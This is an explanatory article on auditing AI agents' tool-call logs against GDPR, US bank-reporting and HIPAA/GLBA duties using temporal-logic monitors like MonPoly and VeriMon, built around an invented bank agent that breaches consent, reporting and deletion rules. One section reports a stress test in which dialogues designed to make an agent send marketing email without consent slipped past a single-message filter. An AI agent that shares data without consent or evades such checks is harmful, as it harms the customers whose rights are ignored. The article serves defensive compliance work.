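# Auditing AI agent logs against legal and regulatory duties with first-order temporal monitoring

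## AI agents, their logs and the duties they are audited against

First-order temporal monitoring checks a time-stamped record of events against rules about who may do what, with whose data, and by when. An auditor writes each rule as a logical formula. A program called a monitor then reads the record and lists each violation, when it occurred, and the people and data involved. Since about 2010, computer scientists have applied the method to US health and financial privacy law, bank reporting rules, companies' internal controls, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In 2026, researchers applied the same tools to the logs of AI agents.

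An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools. A tool is a function that the surrounding software lets the model invoke, such as looking up a customer, sending an email, moving money or deleting a field from a database. The agent works in a loop. It reads a message, picks a tool, fills in the tool's arguments (such as a customer number or an amount), receives the result and continues from there. *VIGIL* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules for agents, treats a run as a finite sequence of these tool calls. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, also take the text of the agent's replies into account, because a reply that repeats a customer's stored address discloses personal data under the GDPR. Microsoft reported in 2026 that Lloyds Banking Group, a British bank, was developing such agents for specific customer and staff tasks.

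### What an agent's log holds

A log is a timestamped record of what a system did. An event is one logged action with its data, for example share(alice, marketing). Software around the model, rather than the agent itself, usually writes the log, mostly through wrappers on the functions that the agent calls. Some systems intercept traffic at a gateway between the agent and outside services, which captures actions that the wrappers miss but gives less context about the task they belonged to.

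*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. Agent logs commonly hold the inputs and outputs of each step (prompts and replies, tool arguments and results), along with timestamps, costs and identifiers that link steps to a run. The identifiers and timestamps are stored in structured fields, while the messages are mostly free text. Fewer logging systems record the agent's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. A log can therefore show in detail that an agent sent an email without showing what permission it had to do so, which is often what an auditor wants to know.

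Kahani and colleagues use six kinds of event in their own monitor: user message, assistant message, tool call, tool result, consent and erasure. A consent event can come only from the application's own opt-in form or consent ledger. If a customer types "I already consented to marketing yesterday", the monitor records only a message. An auditor therefore needs more than the transcript of the conversation. In a bank, some relevant events will come from systems that the agent never touches, such as the one that books cash deposits.

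### Auditing and blocking

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) distinguishes monitoring, auditing and intervention. Monitoring runs alongside the system and detects breaches as they occur. In auditing, someone who may be independent of the firm uses stored logs to check past behavior against a fixed set of requirements. When a monitor predicts a breach, intervention changes what the agent reads or does in order to prevent it.

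Alamdari and colleagues observe that any monitor can also audit a stored log if it is given successively longer prefixes of that log. The two uses put whoever acts on the verdict in different positions. Software that blocks actions must decide before the act, using only the information it has received by then, and a mistaken block stops a lawful transaction. An auditor can wait for missing records and question people, but cannot undo the act.

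The monitor of Kahani and colleagues sits between the agent and its tools. For each event, it forwards the action, strips out data that isn't needed, or blocks the action. It removes blocked actions from the record that the agent works with, but keeps everything, including failed attempts, in a separate audit record.

Software can block an act but not an omission, and this limit matters for law. If a bank must file a report by a certain day and nobody files it, there is no tool call to intercept. A live monitor could raise an alarm when the deadline passes, or shortly before, but somebody would still have to file the report.

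### Three shapes of legal duty

Many of the duties that a log can show someone breaking have one of three shapes.

A duty may set a condition that must hold before an act. Under Article 6(1) of the GDPR, an organization may process personal data only if the person has consented or some other legal ground applies, such as a contract with that person. Commercial rules often take the same form. Alamdari and colleagues give the example "Do not ship the product until after payment is confirmed" for a customer-service application.

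A duty may prohibit an act after some event. For instance, once a customer's data has been erased at the customer's request, the agent must not disclose that customer's details again.

A duty may also require an act within a set time after an event. The time limit is essential. If a rule required only that a firm eventually pay every invoice, no log, however long, could show a breach, because the firm might still pay later.

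*VIGIL* notes that these shapes are known in software verification as precedence, absence and response. Breaking a condition or a prohibition requires an action, which appears in the log, whereas missing a deadline is a failure to act and leaves no entry of its own.

A single legal rule can combine shapes. Consent is the usual example. Article 7(3) of the GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time, so an act that depends on consent is allowed once the customer consents, forbidden once they withdraw, and allowed again if they give fresh consent. An audit therefore has to check that the customer has not withdrawn since their last consent, as well as that the log contains one.

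### A bank's agent and eight events

In this invented example, a bank subject to both the GDPR and US reporting rules runs a customer-service agent. The agent's log contains eight relevant events over 45 days, along with any activity for other customers.

| Day | Logged event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | consent(alice, marketing) | Alice consents to the use of her data for marketing |
| 3 | share(alice, marketing) | The agent shares her data for marketing |
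| 5 | withdraw(alice, marketing) | Alice withdraws her consent |
| 6 | deposit(alice, t1, 12000) | Alice deposits $12,000 in cash; t1 is the transaction number |
| 8 | share(alice, marketing) | The agent shares her data for marketing again |
| 10 | request_deletion(alice, address) | Alice asks the bank to delete her address |
| 24 | report(t1) | The agent reports the deposit to the authorities |
| 45 | delete(alice, address) | The agent deletes the address |

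The auditor checks this log against three simplified rules:

- **Consent rule:** share a customer's data for marketing only under a consent that the customer has not since withdrawn.
- **Reporting rule:** report every cash deposit above $10,000 within 15 days.
- **Deletion rule:** delete a customer's data within 30 days of the customer's request.

The agent broke all three. On day 8 it shared Alice's data, three days after she had withdrawn consent. The report on the deposit was due by day 21 and came on day 24. The deletion was due by day 40 and came on day 45.

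The simplified rules differ from the law to varying degrees, and the reporting rule is the closest to it. In the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency* requires a report of each cash transaction of more than $10,000, including withdrawals and exchanges, with some exceptions. *Filing of reports* gives the bank 15 days after the day of the transaction to file. The $10,000 threshold, which dates from 1970, may change. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in July 2026 that lawmakers from both parties were pressing the Treasury to raise it. Treasury officials were discussing an increase but had left it out of a related rule proposal.

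The consent rule leaves out the other legal grounds that Article 6(1) allows, so a real bank might have a defense for day 8.

Of the three rules, the deletion rule matches the law least closely. Article 17(1) of the GDPR, on the right to erasure ("right to be forgotten"), requires erasure "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. Recital 59, in the regulation's preamble, obliges an organization to respond to requests within one month. Article 12(3) allows one month to tell the person what action it has taken, with up to two further months for complex or numerous requests. *Monitoring the GDPR?* (Arfelt, Basin and Debois, 2019) turned this into a 30-day limit on the deletion itself, which the example also uses. A bank may also have a legal obligation to keep a customer's address, which is one of the exceptions to the right. The entry on day 45 therefore breaches the simplified rule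 but may not breach the law.

### Why a check of single events misses all three breaches

Many safeguards that firms put around language models inspect one message or tool call at a time. Such a filter flags nothing in Alice's log.

The entries for day 3 and day 8 are identical except for the date, so a filter that checks each event alone can't block the sharing on day 8 without also blocking the lawful sharing on day 3. On day 24 the agent files a report that the law requires, and on day 45 it deletes data that a customer asked it to delete. Each action is good conduct taken alone, but the deadlines for them had passed at the end of day 21 and the end of day 40. The log has no entry on either of those days for a filter to check. A filter that looks for large sums would flag the deposit on day 6, which was lawful.

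The filter could catch the sharing on day 8 and the late report on day 24 by checking single events if every share event included the customer's current consent status and every report included the date of the deposit. But another program would still have to work out the consent status from the history. The filter would also miss a report that the bank never files, because there would be no report event to check.

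Kahani and colleagues measured the difference on a retail customer-service agent. They set the agent up to carry out requests without refusing, so that the results would reflect only the safeguard. Without a safeguard, every dialogue designed to make the agent send marketing email without consent succeeded. With Presidio, a Microsoft tool that recognizes personal data in individual messages, 98% still succeeded. Checks of single events are more useful when the violation is visible in one event. Presidio cut the success rate of attempts to make the agent collect needless personal data from 80% to 24% in one set of dialogues and from 100% to 6% in another.

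Sums over time raise the same difficulty. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes a monitor used in much of the work on statutes and illustrates it with a rule that no customer may withdraw more than $10,000 in any 30 days. In its small example log, one customer breaks the rule by withdrawing $6,000 twice, 20 days apart, although neither withdrawal exceeds the limit alone. Another withdraws $2,000 and then $9,000 but stays within the rule because the withdrawals are 40 days apart.

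Alamdari and colleagues tested the alternative of giving a language model the whole log and asking it to find the breaches. Accuracy fell markedly as the relevant events lay further apart and as the number of rules grew. Alice's request and the deletion are 35 days apart, and a real bank's log would have a great many other entries between them.

### From hospitals and banks to agents

Researchers began with two US statutes, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which protects medical records, and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers customers' financial data. These laws were a natural choice because much of their text sets out who may pass whose information to whom, for what purpose, and after what consent or notice, which is close to the form of a logical rule about events. The hospitals and banks they govern also handle far more records than people could check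 by hand. Arfelt and colleagues later described a division of labor for the GDPR that also fits these earlier laws, in which human auditors judge whether a notice or letter has the right content and machines check at scale that the required acts took place when they should have.

In conventional software the rules of conduct are largely fixed in the code, so an auditor can learn a lot by examining the program before anyone uses it. But an agent chooses its tools, arguments and words while it runs. As Kahani and colleagues point out, the same deployment can comply with the law in one dialogue and break it in the next, with no change in code, prompt or model. Tests before release can only sample what an agent might do. *Proof of Execution* (2026) frames the question for such systems as whether each step was authorized, since a final output can look correct without showing this.

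Regulators and firms have started to ask for this kind of evidence. *Proof of Execution* notes that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokerage firms, first addressed how to supervise AI agents and keep records about them in its December 2025 annual oversight report. A 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which Wang and colleagues cite, found that 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, while 21% said they had a mature way of governing them.

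The engine that checks the rules is largely the one researchers built for the older cases, as Kahani and colleagues say of their own system. Their main contribution is the earlier step of turning an agent's free-text conversation into events that can appear in a legal rule.

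## How a rule becomes a formula and a monitor checks it

MonPoly and related monitors read rules written in metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL). A first-order formula can refer to individuals, such as a customer or a transaction. The temporal part of the language expresses what came before or after an event, and the metric part expresses how much time passed between the two.

### Events, time points and operators

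An auditor first fixes a signature, the list of event types and data fields that formulas may mention. The signature for the bank's agent has seven entries:

```
consent(person, purpose)
withdraw(person, purpose)
share(person, purpose)
deposit(person, transaction, amount)
report(transaction)
request_deletion(person, data)
delete(person, data)
```

The monitor reads the log as a trace, an ordered sequence of time points. Each time point has a number (starting from 0), a timestamp and a finite set of events. Alice's eight events fill time points 0 to 7, with the timestamps 0, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10, 24 and 45. Timestamps never decrease, but neighboring time points may share one. Events within a time point have no order. In the mathematical definition, a trace is infinite, and a log is the beginning of one.

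The smallest formulas are single events and comparisons such as a > 10000. In the formula share(p, marketing), p is a variable and marketing is a constant. The formula is true for a given value of p at a time point if the log contains that event at that time point. On day 3, it is true for alice and false for everyone else.

In *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (2008), Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues introduced the algorithm behind MonPoly and built all larger formulas from a few operators. The main operators appear below in the word notation that Arfelt and colleagues use for the GDPR, where φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

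| Formula | True at time point i if |
|---|---|
| NOT φ | φ is false at i |
| φ OR ψ | at least one of φ and ψ is true at i |
| EXISTS x. φ | φ is true at i for at least one value of x |
| φ SINCE[a,b] ψ | ψ is true at some time point j, at or before i and between a and b time units earlier, and φ is true at every time point after j up to and including i |
| φ UNTIL[a,b] ψ | ψ is true at some time point j, at or after i and between a and b time units later, and φ is true at every time point from i up to but not including j |

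The other operators are abbreviations. AND, IMPLIES and FORALL come from the first three rows in the usual way; φ IMPLIES ψ, for example, is (NOT φ) OR ψ. Three more concern time:

- ONCE[a,b] φ abbreviates TRUE SINCE[a,b] φ. It is true if φ held at some point between a and b time units ago.
- EVENTUALLY[a,b] φ abbreviates TRUE UNTIL[a,b] φ. It is true if φ will hold at some point between a and b time units from now.
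- ALWAYS[a,b] φ abbreviates NOT EVENTUALLY[a,b] NOT φ. It is true if φ holds at every time point in that stretch.

An operator without an interval has no time limit. The full language also has operators for the previous and the next time point, and later versions add sums and counts.

### The three rules as formulas

The consent rule needs SINCE:

```
ALWAYS FORALL p.
  share(p, marketing) IMPLIES
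  ((NOT withdraw(p, marketing)) SINCE consent(p, marketing))
```

On day 3 the agent shares Alice's data. She consented on day 0 and had not withdrawn consent by day 3, so the SINCE part is true and the rule holds. On day 8 the agent shares her data again, but she withdrew consent on day 5 and has not renewed it. The sharing is true and the SINCE part is false, so the implication is false. At the other six time points the agent shares nothing, so the implication is true regardless of Alice's consent. A formula with ONCE consent(p, marketing) in place of the SINCE part would have missed the violation, because Alice did once consent.

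The definition of SINCE also settles cases that the English rule leaves open. If a withdrawal and a sharing occur at the same time point, the sharing is a violation. If a consent and a withdrawal occur at the same time point, the consent counts and later sharing is allowed. The result can therefore depend on how the auditor groups events into time points.

The other two rules look forward in time:

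```
ALWAYS FORALL p, t, a.
  (deposit(p, t, a) AND a > 10000) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,15] report(t)

ALWAYS FORALL p, d.
  request_deletion(p, d) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,30] delete(p, d)
```

In the reporting rule, the variable t ties the report to the deposit, so a report on another transaction does not count. The formula is false on day 6 because the log has no report(t1) from day 6 to day 21. The deletion rule is false on day 10 because the log has no deletion of Alice's address between then and day 40. A missed deadline leaves no log entry, so each violation is attached to the event that created the duty.

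| Rule | Day of the violation | Last day to comply | Entry that reveals the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 8 | none | day 8 |
| Reporting | 6 | 21 | day 24 |
| Deletion | 10 | 40 | day 45 |

The example counts time in whole days. Real timestamps are usually in seconds, MonPoly's default unit, in which the interval [0,15d] means exactly 1,296,000 seconds. If Alice made her deposit on the morning of day 6, a monitor using seconds would report a filing on the afternoon of day 21 as late. That filing would be on time, because the regulation gives the bank 15 days after the day of the transaction. An auditor can avoid this error by converting the timestamps to days before running the monitor.

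### From formula to tables

A monitor looks for counterexamples, so it evaluates the negation of the rule. For the consent rule this is

```
share(p, marketing) AND
NOT ((NOT withdraw(p, marketing)) SINCE consent(p, marketing))
```

The negated formula omits ALWAYS because the monitor evaluates it at every time point anyway. It also omits FORALL, which leaves p as a free variable, meaning that no quantifier covers it. At each time point, the monitor therefore returns a table of all the values of p that make the negated formula true. An empty table means that nobody's data was involved in a violation at that time point.

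*Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective* (Basin, Krstić and colleagues) describes the formula as a tree of database operations, which the monitor evaluates from the bottom up. The leaves are tables of the events at the current time point, such as a table of the people whose data the agent has just shared. Each operator makes a new table from the tables below it. AND joins rows that agree on their common variables. AND NOT removes rows from the first table that have a match in the second. OR merges two tables, EXISTS drops a column, and a comparison such as a > 10000 filters rows.

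These are standard relational database operations. The temporal operators, however, depend on other time points, so the monitor keeps an auxiliary table for each of them and updates it as it reads the log.

For SINCE, the 2008 algorithm stores each match of the right-hand side together with its age. In the consent rule, a row holds a person and the number of days since that person consented. At each new time point the monitor updates the table in three steps:

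1. It adds the elapsed time to every age and removes rows older than the interval allows.
2. It removes rows for which the left-hand side is now false, here the people who have just withdrawn.
3. It adds a row of age 0 for everyone who has just consented.

The monitor then takes the people whose data the agent has just shared and removes those who appear in the updated table. Anyone left over is a violation. Alice's log gives the following:

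| Day | Event | Stored table (person, age) | Data shared for marketing | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | consent | (alice, 0) | none | none |
| 3 | share | (alice, 3) | alice | none |
| 5 | withdraw | empty | none | none |
| 6 | deposit | empty | none | none |
| 8 | share | empty | alice | alice |
| 10 | request_deletion | empty | none | none |
| 24 | report | empty | none | none |
| 45 | delete | empty | none | none |

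The monitor never rereads the log. By day 8, Alice has no row in the stored table because she withdrew her consent, and the monitor needs no other record of her earlier consent or withdrawal. For a bank with many customers, the table would hold one row for each person whose consent is still in force.

The ages have no effect in this rule because its SINCE has no time limit. If consent lapsed after a year, the auditor would write SINCE[0,365], and step 1 would remove each row once its age passed 365.

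### Verdicts that wait for later entries

The reporting rule depends on later events, so the monitor often cannot give a verdict for a time point when it first reads that point. It keeps a record open for each time point until its 15 days run out, and adds any transaction the bank reports in the meantime to that record.

After day 10, the monitor has six open records, for days 0, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, all empty because the bank has reported nothing. By the next entry, on day 24, the 15-day period has ended for the first five, so the monitor completes them. Day 6 has one deposit above $10,000, with transaction number t1. The record for that day does not contain t1, so the monitor outputs the deposit as a violation. The report that arrives on day 24 goes into the records for day 10, whose period runs to day 25, and day 24, but has no effect because neither day has a large deposit.

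Any entry dated day 22 or later would have had the same effect. If another customer had made a deposit on day 22, the monitor would have reported the violation two days sooner. A bank that wants prompt alarms could therefore send a live monitor a timestamp every day, even when nothing happens.

Some violations come later than they need to. Suppose a rule bars the agent from sharing a customer's data after an objection until a member of staff has reviewed the objection, and requires the review within 15 days:

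```
ALWAYS FORALL p.
  objection(p) IMPLIES ((NOT share(p, marketing)) UNTIL[0,15] review(p))
```

If the agent shares the data two days after the objection and no review has taken place, no later event can undo the breach. MonPoly may still delay its verdict until the 15 days are over. Basin and colleagues explain that their monitors set the delay from the intervals in the formula, without checking whether the outcome is already certain. The delay makes no difference to an audit of stored logs, but it matters for a monitor that is supposed to raise an alarm.

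By default, MonPoly adds one more time point after the last log entry, with the largest timestamp it can represent. This closes every open record on the assumption that nothing else happened. If the auditor received Alice's log on day 20, MonPoly would report her deposit as a violation even though the bank still had until day 21 to file. The auditor can turn this behavior off, but then recent duties get no verdict. Alternatively, the auditor can keep the default and treat a reported violation as still open if its deadline falls after the end of the log.

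### Which rules a monitor can check

A rule is monitorable if every violation can be detected from some finite stretch of the log and the monitor can evaluate its formula. Rules can fail either condition.

The first condition separates safety properties from liveness properties. A safety property rules out something bad, and every violation of it has a bad prefix, which is a beginning of the trace that breaks the property however the trace continues. Alice's log up to day 24 is a bad prefix for the reporting rule, but her log up to day 10 is not, because the bank could still have filed in time. A liveness property, such as the duty to pay every invoice eventually, requires something good to happen but sets no deadline, so it has no bad prefixes.

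Arfelt and colleagues formalized the GDPR's limit on storage, under which an organization may keep personal data no longer than it needs them. Their formula requires the organization to eventually delete whatever data it collects. The formula sets no deadline, so it is a liveness property, and they classed it as impossible to monitor.

MonPoly avoids the problem by accepting only formulas in which every EVENTUALLY and UNTIL has an upper time limit, apart from the ALWAYS at the front. All such rules are safety properties. The restriction is stricter than it has to be, as the ban on using erased data shows. An auditor could write it in two ways:

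```
ALWAYS FORALL p, d. delete(p, d) IMPLIES ALWAYS NOT use(p, d)
ALWAYS FORALL p, d. use(p, d) IMPLIES NOT ONCE delete(p, d)
```

The two formulas are true of exactly the same traces, and a single forbidden use violates both. MonPoly cannot handle the first because the formula's inner ALWAYS covers an unbounded stretch of future time. It accepts the second, which looks back from the use, and Arfelt and colleagues wrote the rule in that form.

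Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, give a more exact test for timed logics without individuals. They call a formula violation monitorable if a monitor can detect every violation of it without raising false alarms. A formula passes if every UNTIL without a time constraint lies inside an odd number of negations. The ban on using erased data passes in both forms. The rule "every request is eventually followed by a grant" fails because "eventually" expands to an unconstrained UNTIL, which here lies inside an even number of negations. If the grant must come within 5 time units, that UNTIL has a constraint and the formula passes.

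The second condition is that the tables must be finite. The formula NOT consent(p, marketing) is true for every value of p that has not just consented. MFOTL assumes infinitely many possible values, so the table for this formula would be infinite. MonPoly therefore restricts where negation can appear. In φ AND NOT ψ, for instance, every free variable of ψ must also occur in φ, so that φ supplies a finite table from which rows can be removed. All three example rules meet this requirement.

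Basin and colleagues, in their description of MonPoly, show how a natural attempt at a formula can fail. A policy requires a manager to approve every published report within six days. The tempting version is

```
publish(r) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,6] approve(m, r)
```

If nobody approves report r, the negated formula is true for r combined with any value of m whatever, which gives infinitely many rows. MonPoly cannot repair this automatically, so the auditor has to write the negated formula by hand:

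```
publish(r) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,6] EXISTS m. approve(m, r)
```

The change also corrects the meaning. MonPoly treats a free variable as if it were bound by FORALL, so the first version would require approval from every possible manager. With the second, MonPoly lists the reports that no manager approved.

Basin and colleagues acknowledge in their retrospective that rewriting formulas by hand can cause errors. They describe an automatic translation for a large class of MFOTL formulas, but when they wrote, they had not finished building it into their monitors. Its output can also be hard to read. In one example, a formula with three events becomes a combination of three separate cases.

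Another way to avoid the restriction is to store tables in a form that can represent infinite sets. One version of MonPoly does this with automata, simple machines that recognize the rows in a table. DejaVu, a monitor for formulas about the past, uses binary decision diagrams, a related data structure. Both allow negation anywhere, but neither can compute sums or counts. The automata version of MonPoly is also far slower than the version that uses ordinary tables.

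A further limit is that no monitor for MFOTL can reliably detect rules that contradict themselves. No trace can satisfy such a rule, so it is violated before the first event, and an ideal monitor would report it immediately. To do that, the monitor would have to decide whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning true of at least one trace. This problem is undecidable for MFOTL, so no program can answer it correctly for every formula. An auditor therefore cannot count on a tool to find every conflict in a set of rules. Suppose one rule requires the bank to delete an address within 30 days of a request and another requires it to keep all addresses for five years. A person would notice the conflict at once, but a monitor would only report whichever rule the bank broke.

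### Other ways to write rules

Propositional temporal logic has the same time operators but no variables, so its events are facts like "someone consented" or "the agent shared data", which don't identify the customer. Suppose a second customer, Bob, consents on day 7. In a propositional version of the consent rule, his consent would make the SINCE part true again on day 8, and the monitor would miss the violation of Alice's rights. An auditor could write a separate copy of the rule for each customer, but would need to know all the customers in advance.

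In exchange, propositional monitors need much less memory. For some propositional logics, Basin and colleagues describe monitors whose memory use does not grow with the length of the log. No monitor can do this for every first-order rule. To evaluate ONCE delete(p, d), for example, a monitor has to store every deletion it has read, which in the worst case is the whole log.

Stateless policy languages such as Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent, have the opposite limitation. A Rego rule can refer to individuals and compare their data, but each decision depends only on the request and any other data the surrounding system supplies. Like a filter on single events, the rule needs another program to work out Alice's consent status from the history, whereas an MFOTL formula can do this with the SINCE operator.

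An ordinary database query comes closest to what the monitor does. With the whole log in a database, an auditor could find all three violations by comparing timestamps in SQL, the standard query language. But a query reflects only the data available when someone runs it. A search on day 20 for large deposits with no report within 15 days would list Alice's deposit a day before the deadline, unless the query excluded periods that were still running. The monitor handles such periods through its open records.

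The other difference is storage. In 2008, Basin and colleagues compared their monitor with an earlier method for a logic that treats time as an ordinary variable, much as SQL treats a timestamp as an ordinary column. That logic can express everything MFOTL can, but the storage needed for monitoring could grow as a tower of exponentials whose height depends on how deeply the formula nests its quantifiers. For MFOTL, storage grows only as a polynomial in the number of distinct values in the log, provided that the number of time points sharing a timestamp is limited.

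### What a verdict contains

For each violation, MonPoly prints the timestamp, the number of the time point and the values of the free variables. It prints timestamp 8, time point 4 and the value alice for the consent rule, and timestamp 6, time point 3 and the values alice, t1 and 12000 for the reporting rule. The auditor controls the amount of detail by choosing which variables to leave free. If EXISTS binds the customer and the amount in the negated reporting rule, the transaction number is the only variable value printed, which may be preferable when the results go to someone with no right to see customer data.

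This locates the violation in the log but does not explain it. The consent verdict does not include the withdrawal on day 5, so someone would have to search Alice's history to find it. That search is easy with a formula this short but may not be with many nested conditions. When Basin and colleagues monitored the Internet Computer, a distributed computing platform, they found that its engineers valued detailed information about violations because it helped them find the cause.

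Newer monitors can attach a proof to their verdicts. *A Verified Proof Checker for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Herasimau, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that explains each MFOTL verdict with a proof tree, which breaks it down into verdicts on the parts of the formula. For Alice, a proof would have to show that the agent shared her data on day 8, that she withdrew on day 5, and that no consent from her appears from day 5 to day 8. A separate program, which Herasimau and colleagues proved correct, can check the proof against the log, so an auditor does not have to trust the monitor. This could be useful in a dispute, where the audited firm may have no reason to trust the auditor's software.

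### Errors in the monitors themselves

A monitor is a complicated program and can be wrong. The developers of MonPoly found and fixed various errors in it over the years. Frustrated by this cycle, they built VeriMon, a simplified version with a mathematical proof of correctness. They wrote the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of an argument. Schneider, Basin and colleagues report in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* that the definitions and proofs took about 3,000 lines. The proof establishes that every violation VeriMon reports is real under the definition of MFOTL, and that VeriMon eventually reports every violation that the log makes certain.

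Schneider and colleagues then used VeriMon to test other monitors. They generated 1,000 random formulas for each combination of two to five operators and up to six free variables, and ran each formula on four random logs of 20 to 100 time points. When two monitors disagreed, they used VeriMon's answer as the reference.

The tests exposed two errors in MonPoly. It sometimes reported an extra violation at a time point after the end of the log. It also gave wrong results for certain formulas of the form φ AND NOT (ψ SINCE φ), when the variables appeared in a different order in the two copies of φ. Schneider and colleagues traced this error to a heavily optimized part of the code. The negated consent rule has a similar form, but the error would not affect it because the rule has only one variable and a different event in each position.

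DejaVu differed from VeriMon in three ways, all involving formulas with equalities or other comparisons. It could not read formulas made up only of comparisons. In the other two cases, it missed violations because it considers only values that have already appeared in the log. Its developers had partly documented this choice.

The first version of VeriMon was slower than MonPoly. On one test formula it processed about 4,000 events per second, compared with 23,000 for MonPoly. In *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*, Basin, Dardinier and colleagues later added faster algorithms and support for sums and averages, and extended the proof to cover them. They also found more errors in MonPoly by the same kind of testing. The proof of the original monitor is still public, in a version dated February 6, 2026 (Schneider and Traytel, 2026).

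The proof does not cover the MonPoly code that VeriMon uses to read formulas and logs. Nobody had verified that code when Basin and colleagues wrote their retrospective, and a mistake in it could still produce a wrong verdict. The proof also does not show that the formula matches the law, so if an auditor writes ONCE where the law calls for SINCE, VeriMon will check the wrong rule.

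## Permissions and prohibitions in US health and financial privacy law

HIPAA's Privacy Rule governs when hospitals, health insurers and other "covered entities" may pass on patients' health information. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA) does the same for financial institutions and their customers' data. Between 2006 and 2010, researchers wrote the disclosure rules of both laws in temporal logic. The quotations below come from the versions of the laws they used.

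### Contextual integrity

The researchers took their structure from contextual integrity, a philosophical theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, by Datta, Blocki and colleagues, summarizes the theory's central claim as a right to the appropriate flow of personal information. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the setting. It is appropriate for a patient's test results to go to the patient's doctor, but not for the doctor to pass them to people who have no part in the treatment.

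The theory describes such flows through norms of transmission. Each norm specifies the roles of the sender, the recipient and the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which the sender may share it. For example, the condition may be that the person consents, or that the recipient keeps the information confidential.

Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, wrote such norms in temporal logic, so that a norm could also refer to earlier and later actions. They drew examples from HIPAA, GLBA and a law on children's online privacy, but covered only five clauses of HIPAA and four of GLBA.

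The work on HIPAA and GLBA took its norms from the statutes and used contextual integrity only to organize them. It is therefore largely unaffected by Diamantis's argument in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that the theory, as a legal standard, would systematically favor companies that want more data.

### What the 2010 formalization covers

In *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (2010), DeYoung, Garg and colleagues extended the 2006 logic to create PrivacyLFP and applied it to large parts of both laws. Their companion report, *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws* (2010), gives the formulas alongside the legal text and explanations in about 120 pages.

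| Section | Subject |
|---|---|
| HIPAA 164.502 | General rules on disclosure |
| HIPAA 164.506 | Treatment, payment and health care operations |
| HIPAA 164.508 | Disclosures that need the patient's authorization |
| HIPAA 164.510 | Disclosures that the patient must have a chance to refuse |
| HIPAA 164.512 | Disclosures that need neither, such as some to police or public health authorities |
| HIPAA 164.514 | Other requirements, including those for de-identified data |
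| HIPAA 164.524 | Patients' access to their own records |
| GLBA 6802 | Disclosures to outside companies |
| GLBA 6803 | Privacy notices to customers |

The formulas leave out sections that set a goal without prescribing particular actions. GLBA §6801, for instance, requires government agencies to set standards for the security of customer records but does not specify what a bank must do. Within the sections they cover, the formulas address disclosures but not how a hospital's own staff use data. They also cannot express the duty to keep signed authorization forms, so a hospital could satisfy every formula and still violate the Privacy Rule.

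### How permissions and prohibitions combine

DeYoung and colleagues sort the clauses into two kinds. A positive norm is a permission: a disclosure may occur *if* some condition holds. A negative norm is a restriction: a disclosure may occur *only if* some condition holds. A disclosure is lawful when it satisfies at least one positive norm and all the negative norms. In the word notation used for MFOTL, with P for positive norms and N for negative ones, this is

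```
ALWAYS FORALL sender, recipient, message.
  send(sender, recipient, message) IMPLIES
  ((P1 OR P2 OR ...) AND (N1 AND N2 AND ...))
```

Under HIPAA and GLBA, a restriction overrides any permission. Barth and colleagues had conjectured that privacy laws work this way, and DeYoung and colleagues found that both statutes do. The full HIPAA formula tests each type of data about each patient separately, so one forbidden item makes the whole message unlawful.

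**A permission.** HIPAA §164.506(c)(2) lets a covered entity pass on a patient's health information for "treatment activities of a health care provider". In slightly simplified notation, the positive norm is

```
role(sender, covered_entity) AND
role(recipient, provider_of(patient)) AND
data IS_A health_information AND
purpose IS_A treatment_by(recipient)
```

The formula omits the patient's consent because the law does not require it here. DeYoung and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the common view of privacy as control over one's own data, but is consistent with contextual integrity. They also added a condition, unstated in the law's text, that the recipient be a provider for this particular patient. Without it, a hospital could send records to doctors who have no role in the patient's care.

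**A prohibition.** Under HIPAA §164.508(a)(2), a covered entity needs the patient's authorization before it uses or discloses psychotherapy notes, with some exceptions. The negative norm is an implication:

```
(role(sender, covered_entity) AND data IS_A psychotherapy_notes)
IMPLIES authorized(sender, recipient, patient, data, purpose)
```

For other kinds of data, the left-hand side is false, so the norm holds automatically. The right-hand side requires that the patient sent the hospital a valid authorization for this disclosure at some earlier time, and that the authorization has not expired and the patient has not revoked it. The monitor would check this at the moment of disclosure, so a later revocation does not make an earlier disclosure unlawful. Alice's consent rule worked the same way, except that a HIPAA revocation cancels a particular authorization.

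**An exception.** A hospital may disclose psychotherapy notes without authorization to defend itself in a legal action that the patient has brought. DeYoung and colleagues attach exceptions to a negative norm with OR:

```
((role(sender, covered_entity) AND data IS_A psychotherapy_notes)
 IMPLIES authorized(sender, recipient, patient, data, purpose))
OR
(role(sender, covered_entity) AND
 purpose IS_A legal_defense(sender, patient))
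```

The exception lifts only this restriction. The hospital still needs a positive norm, which here could be its permission to disclose records for its own health care operations. The Privacy Rule lists legal defense among those operations.

Exceptions to a permission, by contrast, add a condition with AND. For example, one clause allows a hospital to report suspected domestic violence, but another requires it to inform the victim of the report.

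The following invented disclosures by a hospital show how the pieces combine, assuming that each disclosure satisfies all the other negative norms.

| Disclosure | Does a permission hold? | Does the rule on psychotherapy notes hold? | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
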